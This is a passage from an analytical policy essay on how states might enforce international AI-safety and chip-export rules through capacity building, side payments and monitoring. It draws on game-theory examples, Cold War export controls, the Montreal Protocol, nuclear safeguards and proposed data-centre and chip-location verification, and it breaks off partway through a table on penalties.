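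Malaysia's history only partly supports the objection. For years the Act failed to keep a North Korean arms business out, and in 2026 Malaysia still had no import licences for AI chips. But when American pressure gave it a reason to act on chips, it set up a permit system within months and was seizing servers within a year. A country without such a law or trained officers would have needed far longer, however strong the pressure.

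It may therefore be best to build capacity before a government wants to use it, but this is hard to justify to donors. For years, a donor would see a law that nobody applies and officers with little to do, which is also what it would see in a country that never intended to enforce the law.

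## Side payments: compensating states that gain little from enforcing

Training and equipment do little to increase enforcement by a state that could enforce but gains too little from doing so. Other governments can instead offer it a side payment, meaning money, technology or market access in return for more enforcement than it would otherwise choose. In the three-state example, A and B would gain enough from a common enforcement level of 6 to compensate C for accepting it.

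### When a payment holds an agreement together

An agreement among unequal states that raises the level of a weakest-link good can be stable only with side payments. Caparrós and Finus prove that when side payments are allowed, at least one such agreement is stable and leaves no state worse off than before.

An agreement is stable in this sense if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. When a member leaves, the others continue the agreement and choose the level that is best for them as a group. Whether A, B and C can sustain a level of 6 therefore depends on what each would get by leaving.

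If A left, B and C would choose a level of 4, and A would get 32 without paying anyone. If B left, A and C would still choose 6, so B would get 18 whether it stayed or left. If C left, C would go back to 2, and A and B would have to match it.

| State | Payoff at 6, before payments | Payoff if it leaves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 32 | 10 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| C | −6 | 2 | −8 |
| Total | 54 | 52 | 2 |

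A would pay up to 10 to keep the agreement, C needs at least 8 to accept it, and B will pay nothing. Any payment from A to C between 8 and 10 therefore works.

The margin is thin, and it disappears if C gains nothing from safety. The best level for the three together is then 5⅓, with a joint payoff of about 42.7. If A left, B and C would settle at 3, and A would get 25.5. If B left, A and C would choose 5, and B would get 17.5. C would get 0 by leaving. These payoffs from leaving add up to 43, so no division of the 42.7 would keep all three in.

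A and C can still make a deal without B. At an enforcement level of 5, A gains 37.5 compared with no enforcement and C loses 12.5, so both are better off if A pays C any amount between those two figures. B would also enforce at 5, since that is below its stand-alone level of 6, but it would not share the payment to C. A state can therefore free ride on side payments, even though it cannot free ride on enforcement under a weakest-link rule.

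Donors may therefore wait for each other to pay. If A paid C the minimum of 12.5, A would be left with 25. If B paid instead, B and C would settle at 3, and A would get 25.5 without paying. Each would rather the other paid, but both would end up with zero if neither did.

According to Caparrós and Finus, side payments work best when one state is much keener than the rest and none is much less keen. In one of their numerical examples, three fairly similar states cannot sustain an agreement, but adding a fourth that values the good at least twice as much makes an agreement among all four stable. In the 2020 version of their paper, they add that the inequalities that favour stability tend to go with small gains from cooperation. A state far less keen than the others holds everyone back, so including it would do the most good but also require the largest payment.

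### Holding out for more

In the first example, C cannot get more than 10 from A, because A could refuse and let B pay for a level of 4. If B did not exist, A's alternative would be a level of 2 and a payoff of 18, so C could demand up to 24. A second potential donor therefore limits what C can demand from the first, even if the second never pays anything.

These calculations assume that everyone knows what each state gains. In practice, a state might enforce less than it would like so that donors think it needs a larger payment. Suppose C gains 2 per unit of safety but convinces A that it gains nothing. A would pay it 12.5 to enforce at 5, and C would end up with 10. If A had known the truth and paid the minimum, C would have ended up with 2. C might have to stop enforcing during negotiations to convince A, but it would lose only 2 a year by doing so if the payoffs are annual.

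Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, some Russian chemical plants could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants. The plants produced far more of the gas once producing more of it earned them more credits.

### COCOM and section 5(k)

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes it as an informal group that worked largely out of public view. COCOM began in 1949, grew to 17 members and dissolved in 1994. Any member could block a decision.

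American aid helped hold the group together at first. The Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion, and under the Battle Act of 1951 a country that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose its aid. Presidents preferred using the law's exceptions to cutting off an ally, so members had less to fear than the text suggested.

By the 1980s, the larger problem was countries outside COCOM that could re-export controlled goods or make their own. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) called surveillance of exports to these countries "the weakest link in the multilateral system". A COCOM subcommittee had listed Singapore and Malaysia among the countries that did not share COCOM's aims and had few or no controls.

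COCOM asked such countries for five things, which the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists:

- import certificates and proof of delivery
- control over re-exports of goods from COCOM countries
- control over exports of the same kinds of goods made at home
- cooperation with checks before and after a shipment
- help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones

In return, the United States offered easier export licences. Section 5(k) of its Export Administration Act, reproduced in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), required the government to treat countries with comparable controls as it treated COCOM members. American officials promised to grant nine licensing benefits in steps as a country adopted the five measures. One benefit was a decision on each licence application within 15 days, unless officials asked for 15 more.

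By late 1990, Switzerland and Finland had eight of the nine benefits, and Austria was about to get the same package. Singapore had only two, both granted in October 1987, the year of the Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal over illegal machine-tool sales to the Soviet Union. One was already outdated, and the other covered only sales to government agencies. According to the 1991 report, neither was among the benefits worth much.

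In 1987, none of the agreements came close to what the United States had asked for, and most left out goods that the partner country made itself. The reward for cooperating was also small, because only the United States offered it. Most other COCOM members hardly restricted sales to non-Communist countries, so they had few restrictions to lift. The National Academies concluded that there was no COCOM-wide reward for cooperating and "no real penalty" for refusing. British officials told its panel that some members were themselves allowing controlled technology to be re-exported.

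According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Singapore did not pass its Strategic Goods (Control) Act until 2002, 15 years after it first received licensing benefits. By then it was completing a free-trade agreement with the United States, a much bigger reward than faster licences, and the attacks of September 2001 had made export controls more urgent for Washington. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but the licensing benefits alone had evidently not been enough. They seem to have worked better in Switzerland and Austria, which already had some controls and so had less to change.

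### The Multilateral Fund

Payments worked much better under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to need millions of refrigerators, and they objected to paying more for new chemicals when richer countries had caused the damage.

In 1990, the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment to use a safer chemical, for example, the Fund pays the extra cost but not the factory's ordinary expenses. The first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion, and they set a budget of $965 million for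 2024–26.

The Fund often pays in instalments that depend on results. In 1999, it agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to stop producing ozone-destroying CFCs by 2010. Each annual payment required verified cuts. Both countries ended production ahead of schedule, except for small amounts for medical inhalers, although scientists later traced new emissions of one CFC to eastern China. Instalments reduce the risk that a state takes the money and then stops enforcing, because it would lose the remaining payments.

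Donors have nevertheless had to pay more than once. Many companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to the ozone layer but still harm it. In 2013, the Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to stop producing most of those too. The donors were partly responsible for this second expense, since the members had brought forward the HCFC deadline in 2007. The Fund does not pay to convert equipment installed after a cut-off date, to discourage companies from building factories in order to collect money for converting them.

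The Fund also discourages donors from waiting for each other to pay. It divides the bill according to the United Nations' scale for members' dues, so no donor has to negotiate its share from scratch. A few donors have still failed to pay, and Russia contributed nothing for years, but most of the money has arrived.

Conditions were unusually favourable, however. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so China and India had a reason to join besides the payments. Substitutes were available at a modest cost. Protecting the ozone layer is also a summation good because it depends on total emissions, so the other members' cuts would have been worth making even if India had never joined. The Fund is good evidence that donors can run a payment scheme for decades without recipients keeping the money and failing to make the cuts. It is weaker evidence on whether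 donors could buy the cooperation of the last holdout when the agreement's success depends on that state.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994, the United States offered side payments to a single, very reluctant state, North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, let international inspectors monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle the site. In return, the United States promised to arrange the construction of two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making weapons, with a target date of 2003. It also promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

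The reactors were expected to cost about $4.6 billion. South Korea agreed to pay 70 per cent and Japan about $1 billion. The United States, which had negotiated the deal, paid mainly for oil and spent roughly $400 million in all. Congress was reluctant to fund even that share, oil shipments often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002.

North Korea kept the plutonium freeze for eight years. It made no new plutonium at Yongbyon, and it never finished two larger reactors that could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year. But it was also secretly working on enriching uranium, with help from Khan's network. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002. The donors stopped sending oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. By then the donors had spent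 about $1.5 billion on two other reactors, which were never finished.

When American intelligence suspected a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, North Korea also demanded $300 million to let inspectors in. It settled for far less, in the form of food aid and help with growing potatoes. In 1999 the inspectors found a large, empty tunnel complex, but North Korea had still learned that it could charge for inspections.

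The Agreed Framework was arguably a bargain, since it brought eight years without new plutonium for a few hundred million dollars of American money, and what followed its collapse was worse. Critics usually treat it as proof that paying a government like North Korea's is foolish, but a more useful criticism is that the payments secured only the part of the deal that inspectors could check. Inspectors could see that the reactor at Yongbyon was shut down, while uranium work continued at sites they weren't monitoring. A state paid to stop dangerous AI training could similarly keep its registered data centres compliant and train somewhere else.

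### Chip access for the Gulf

No government yet pays another to enforce an AI safety rule. The closest arrangements give countries access to American chips in return for promises, mostly to keep the chips away from China.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest. In 2024, its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025, the UAE government promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology against diversion. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each if they met security and reporting requirements.

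These were recognisable side payments, in which chips arrived in batches, each with conditions. In July 2026, however, the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, buy advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the department's reasons included decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in that year's American and Israeli strikes, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* also presents the change as a reward for help in the war. Ata, in *Major US boost for UAE*, notes that the UAE is the first Arab country with this status.

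The chief executive of Core42, a G42 company that no longer needs licences, argues that the UAE's higher US export status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026). He may be right if companies with a valuable privilege take care not to lose it. But a reward for military help improves enforcement only if Washington would withdraw it over lax enforcement, and punishing a wartime partner over missing servers would be awkward. Ending individual licences probably also leaves American officials with fewer records of who received which chips.

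A donor government's motives can be mixed too. In the same rule, the Trump administration promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its risks to national security. Whatever the reasons for the decision, other governments could conclude that they will get chips more quickly by staying on good terms with Washington than by improving their customs work.

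### Pax Silica and the exports programme

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries cooperating on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. In November 2026, ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes the declaration as an effort to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. It is also meant to reduce dependence on foreign supply chains, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026).

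The signatories have promised more coordination than enforcement. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Signing did not exempt Singapore from the American chip rule of 19 November, which also covers Malaysia, a non-signatory.

Some states may receive money for enforcement. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but questions how the United States would finance and oversee them. The Panama project would be an unusually direct payment for enforcement, on one of the world's busiest shipping routes. But $50 million is only about four times the value of the servers that Malaysian customs officers seized in June 2026.

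The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is more commercial. It uses government loans and other support to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad. The sales must comply with American export controls, but the order does not call for the buyer's government to inspect data centres or regulate dangerous training. The program's main aim is to get other countries to use American AI instead of Chinese AI, and a seller with that aim may not want to burden customers with conditions.

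The United States could use the same benefits to improve enforcement, following the model of section 5(k). Malaysia could earn faster licences by introducing import licences for AI chips, then further benefits by registering the end users of its data centres and sharing customs records. Access to American chips is worth far more to Malaysia than 5(k) licences were to Singapore, because Malaysia's data-centre boom depends on those chips. Since the November rule already restricts the chips, the United States could compensate Malaysia by relaxing that restriction, without asking Congress for money.

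The payment would still have to outweigh what Malaysia lost by turning away Chinese customers. In the first half of 2026, Malaysia approved data-centre investment worth several times the total that donors have given the Multilateral Fund since 1991. But it would not need compensation for all of that investment, because much of the money is spent on imported servers and Malaysia keeps mainly the wages, the taxes and the income from selling land and power. The loss would be smaller still if other customers rented the same buildings.

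### Paying with the chips a rule controls

Some researchers want a broader bargain in which countries that comply with safety rules share the benefits of AI. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and coordinate controls to stop outside countries from undercutting the group's rules. Members would therefore have to enforce safety rules at home and limits on exports. No government has adopted the plan.

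The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. That history is a warning, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

Chips raise the same difficulty, because a country paid in chips to enforce a training limit could become capable of breaking it. In 2025, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42, equivalent to about 78,000 H100s if each Blackwell counts as a little over two. In theory, a training run on those chips could reach the highest threshold in the draft treaties in about a year. The donor would also lose much of its leverage once it delivered the chips, since it could refuse to send more but could not easily recover the old ones.

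Donors can avoid part of this problem by paying with computing power in data centres outside the recipient's country. A government would get the use of 10,000 chips for its hospitals and universities, and the donor could cut off access within a day if the government stopped enforcing. Many governments would dislike depending on the donor, however, and would ask for a larger payment to accept it. They might also look for another supplier. Huawei makes too few advanced chips to compete seriously with such an offer in 2026, but if that changes, recipients will be able to demand more for the same promises.

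## Monitoring: finding out who is not enforcing

Donors that pay for enforcement in instalments need to know whether the recipient is enforcing, and other states need to know this to decide how much to enforce themselves. In a weakest-link good, monitoring therefore assures willing states that their effort is not wasted and shows which state is weak and why.

### What states gain from knowing

Suppose that in the three-state example, C promises to enforce at 6 but secretly stays at 2. A and B believe the promise and enforce at 6. The safety level is still 2, so A's payoff is 2 instead of the 18 it would have had by also stopping at 2, and B's is −6 instead of 10. Monitoring would let A and B avoid this wasted effort or offer C a better deal, though it would not make C care more about safety.

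Assurance that others will act is worth more in a large group. With the payoffs in Van Huyck's number game, a government that depends on 39 others would need to believe each was about 98.2% likely to act before acting itself. If monitoring raised its estimate of each one's reliability from 95% to 99.5%, its estimate of the chance that all 39 act would rise from 14% to 82%.

Measuring the overall result does not show who is responsible for it, but inspectors who visit a country can learn more. If customs officers keep no records of AI servers, the country probably lacks the capacity to enforce. If there are complete records of suspicious shipments but nobody followed them up, the problem is more likely to be unwillingness.

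### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for AI inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirm that they use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Before 1991, a government declared its material and the sites that held it, and inspectors checked the declaration. They counted and weighed the material, compared the results with the operator's records, and installed seals and cameras. They wanted to notice in time if a country removed enough for a bomb, which the agency put at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency had the power to request special inspections elsewhere, but it did not use this power to search for secret sites.

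Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and accounted for the reactor fuel there. Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings of the same complex, and Iraq was building a much larger enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The agency kept reporting, correctly, that Iraq had not diverted any declared material.

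After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had planned to extract the uranium from its declared reactor fuel between two inspections, but the war interrupted the work. Even declared fuel was therefore less safe under six-monthly inspections than had been assumed.

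### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Its purpose, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), is to let the agency provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Governments have to report on more of their nuclear industry, including research that involves no nuclear material. They must also report trade in specialised nuclear equipment, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, which are difficult to remove completely.

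The wider declaration can be useful even before an inspector arrives. In 2004, months after its protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that some of its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

The IAEA now draws two kinds of conclusion. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol. The agency concluded that 75 of them had all their nuclear material in peaceful use, but for 61 others it could vouch only for the material they had declared. According to an EU statement to the agency's board in 2026, the first group still had 75 states and another 63 were under evaluation, so the protocol takes years of work after a government accepts it.

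Accepting an Additional Protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 47 states, including Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Algeria had signed a protocol in 2018 but not brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Four more states had no full safeguards agreement, and two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought both a full agreement and a protocol into force in 2026.

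Guinea and Somalia had almost nothing to inspect and few officials to deal with the paperwork. Brazil enriches uranium and has a capable nuclear authority. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards because it regards the protocol as voluntary. Somalia and Brazil look the same in a count of missing signatures, but help with paperwork, which could solve the problem in Somalia, would be irrelevant in Brazil.

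Countries with very little nuclear material can also sign a small quantities protocol, which exempts them from most inspections. In 2005 the IAEA's board judged the original version a weakness because it left the agency knowing too little about these countries. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 15 states still had the original version, and that the agency draws no conclusions about them. An AI agreement would probably exempt countries with few chips too, to avoid wasting inspectors' time. The exemption would need to end automatically when a country starts to build large data centres.

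### How air measurements exposed CFC-11

Monitoring does not always need a government's permission. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a chemical used in making insulating foam, by 2010, with small exemptions. CFC-11 still leaks from old foam and refrigerators, but its concentration in the air should fall at a predictable rate. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although governments were reporting almost no production.

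This measurement showed that someone was breaking the rule, but not who. A year later, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used data from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. The team ran weather models backwards to find where the air had been. Emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The origin of the rest remained uncertain because many other industrial regions have few stations close enough.

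In 2018, The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, identified factories using CFC-11, which air samples could not do. They talked to Chinese foam makers, who admitted using the chemical because it was cheap. One factory owner told the newspaper that nobody had come to check. China had banned CFC-11 nationally, so the weak enforcement was local, and a foreign government that looked only at China's laws would have missed it.

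China began nationwide inspections of foam makers in 2018. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly to their level before the increase, and eastern China's emissions also returned to their earlier level. Given the timing, the exposure and the crackdown probably caused the fall, though other causes are possible. Scientists took about five years to discover the breach, which then mostly ended within two. Such a delay is tolerable for a gas that does its damage over decades, but a dangerous training run could be over within months.

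### Declared data centres

Monitors would have to track AI chips, because training a model does not release a distinctive gas that they could detect. Verification then has three parts: checking what happens in declared data centres, following new chips from the factory, and looking for undeclared data centres.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of evidence about how data centres use their chips:

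- security features built into the chips, which record what they compute
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Sensors would help inspectors check whether the work a company declares accounts for all the computation its chips performed. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed for 30 days perform about 10^25 operations. If the company declared work amounting to 6 × 10^24, it would have to explain the other 4 × 10^24, which is four times the lowest training threshold in the draft treaties. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers they trust and see whether the results match.

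Each layer is supposed to provide evidence on its own, so that a cheat has to defeat all six. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of revealing a breach, together they would have an 87.5% chance. But whistleblowing and interviews both fail if a government has chosen loyal staff, so combining them could improve detection much less than if they were independent.

Baker and colleagues based their analysis on published research and 18 expert interviews. They found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they expect cheats could get around the hardware-based layers until engineers have done much more work. Many of the devices are still unbuilt or untested. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

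Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more confident about declared sites. They argue that with inspectors permanently present, anyone who doubts what the chips are doing can have them switched off and confirm that they stay off. This is convincing as a last resort, but a government would hardly accept it as routine for data centres that also run its banks and hospitals. An agreement would still need the unfinished devices to let ordinary work continue.

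The devices must also protect trade secrets. An inspector who could copy a model's weights would create another way for them to be stolen, so monitoring would weaken one safety commitment while verifying another.

### Following new chips

New AI chips are unusually easy to count because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think it is feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could be hidden after that.

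A production record shows the name the buyer gave. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC could presumably have reported exactly how many chips it made for those customers, but not who would end up with them.

Location checks could reveal where chips go after they are sold. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most about 200 km from the server.

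The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives the method a median accuracy of about 60 miles and says that is enough to identify the country almost every time. Researchers at Georgetown University put it at 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either accuracy would be too coarse to reliably distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the water in the Malaysian state of Johor, but good enough to distinguish Johor from Shanghai, which matters far more for the chip controls.

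A location check cannot show who is using the chip. The Chinese companies that rent computing power in Malaysia would pass it, because the chips are where they should be.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use its tool for proving a chip's identity and location. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and provides records for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what will happen to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell and newer chips. Most of the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's record of Megaspeed's sites are Blackwells, so a working requirement might have located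 many of them. American officers' occasional end-use checks did not locate them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. The department could choose among several methods. A July 2025 House draft lists audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American-headquartered companies that control the chips, and location checks based on signal delay. The bill does not require chips to stop working in the wrong place, according to the text quoted in the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

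A certificate is reliable only if the company that signs it is honest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee approved in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones, so a dishonest company could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but Iraq's plan to use the interval between inspections supports the point. The same version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

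The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its November announcement weakens the association's objection.

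By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. The final text was not yet public on 4 December, so it was unclear how strict the location requirement would be.

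### Undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to look for. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, public information links 15.7 million to the company that owns them. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.1 million that Epoch AI attributes to China as a whole and 3.4 million with other owners, some of them known small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million.

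A monitor who knows who owns the chips may still not know which buildings they are in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15% of the chips. It deliberately covered only the largest sites, so a thorough search would find more.

Satellites can find data centres that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Below that size, detection falls sharply, because the sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings and there are many more of them.

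The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one piece of open research by Joshua Clymer, who tested a computer program on images of known data centres. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four small sites are very little evidence of where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may do much better than Clymer's program. But nobody was trying to hide the sites he used, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

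Even so, the figure helps show which thresholds inspectors could hope to enforce. At 40% of maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, about ten months for 10^26, and a month for 10^25. A developer is therefore unlikely to break the highest threshold in the draft treaties at a site too small for satellites to find. But 1,000 H100s could reach the lowest threshold, 10^24 FLOP, in a month, so a developer could break it at a site a tenth of the size that satellites are known to detect.

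Inspectors would face a similar limit. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so an AI agency that made as many visits could inspect each one at least twice a year. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, each of which the agency could inspect once every three to ten years.

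Better software will make small sites matter more. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 H100s today would take 10,000 in a little over two years. Satellites could then no longer reliably find the training site. Records of chip sales would lose less of their value, because they track individual chips however many are in one building. This is a reason to start the records early, while untracked chips are a small share of those the world will eventually have.

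### Governments that refuse access

The Additional Protocol helps only where a government honours it. In 1992 the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium accounts, and in February 1993 it demanded to inspect two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal and restored sanctions. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, IAEA inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities. But in November the agency still had no access to the damaged ones and could not verify the enriched uranium, according to the IAEA (2025).

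Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal of inspection as a sign of a breach, or define it as a breach. Either rule would prevent a government from gaining by refusing. It can also lead to serious mistakes, because an innocent government may refuse in order to protect military secrets or keep its enemies unsure. Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but its long record of obstructing inspectors helped persuade American officials that it did. Defining refusal as a breach of procedure, with a modest and automatic consequence, seems safer than inferring that the country is training a forbidden model.

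Monitoring methods that need no permission are most valuable against such governments. Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan did not need China's consent, and satellites and a chip's response to a distant server do not need a government's consent either. These methods can show inspectors where to look, but they can rarely show what a data centre is computing.

### National inspectors

An agreement could leave inspections to each member's own officials, which would be cheaper and easier for members to accept. The weakest enforcer would then also be the weakest monitor, and its reports would look as reassuring as everyone else's. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production, and China's reports did not show the CFC-11. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China could each confirm that the other's domestic inspections were genuine.

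In 1991, Argentina and Brazil, which both had secretive nuclear programmes, created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites, alongside the IAEA. The inspectors have a reason to be thorough because a breach would harm their own country. The United States and China might accept a similar arrangement more readily than a large international agency, although AI companies would be especially reluctant to let inspectors from a rival AI power near their model weights.

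### Detection without a response

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. The IAEA concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor, and in June 2011 its board reported Syria to the Security Council. The monitoring had worked, although it took almost four years and depended heavily on foreign intelligence. But Russia and China opposed action against Syria, and the Council did not act.

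China responded when other countries exposed the CFC-11 emissions, even though nobody fined it. Its government had already banned the chemical, wanted to keep its good reputation under the treaty, and lost little by closing some small foam factories. Publicity may work equally well on a government that did not know its local officials were failing to enforce the rules. It will have less effect on a government that ordered a dangerous training run itself. In that case, an inspectors' report matters only if other states have already decided how to respond and can do so before the training ends.

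## Penalties for states that enforce weakly

Once monitoring shows that a state enforces a rule badly, other states can penalize it by restricting trade with it, cutting its firms off from their banks, or no longer selling it technology. If the threat of these penalties works, the states that made it give up little, unlike with a side payment, because they don't have to carry it out. If the threat fails, they must either carry it out and damage their own trade or back down.

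### Which states a penalty moves

In the three-state example, suppose the other states enforce at 6 and impose a penalty of 4 for each unit by which a state falls short. The table shows how this affects two states that would otherwise enforce at only 2. One is C, which gains 2 per unit of safety. The other gains 6 per unit, but its enforcement costs are three times as high as C's.

| | C, which gains little | State with costly enforcement |
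|---|---|---|
| Effort without the penalty | 2 | 2 |
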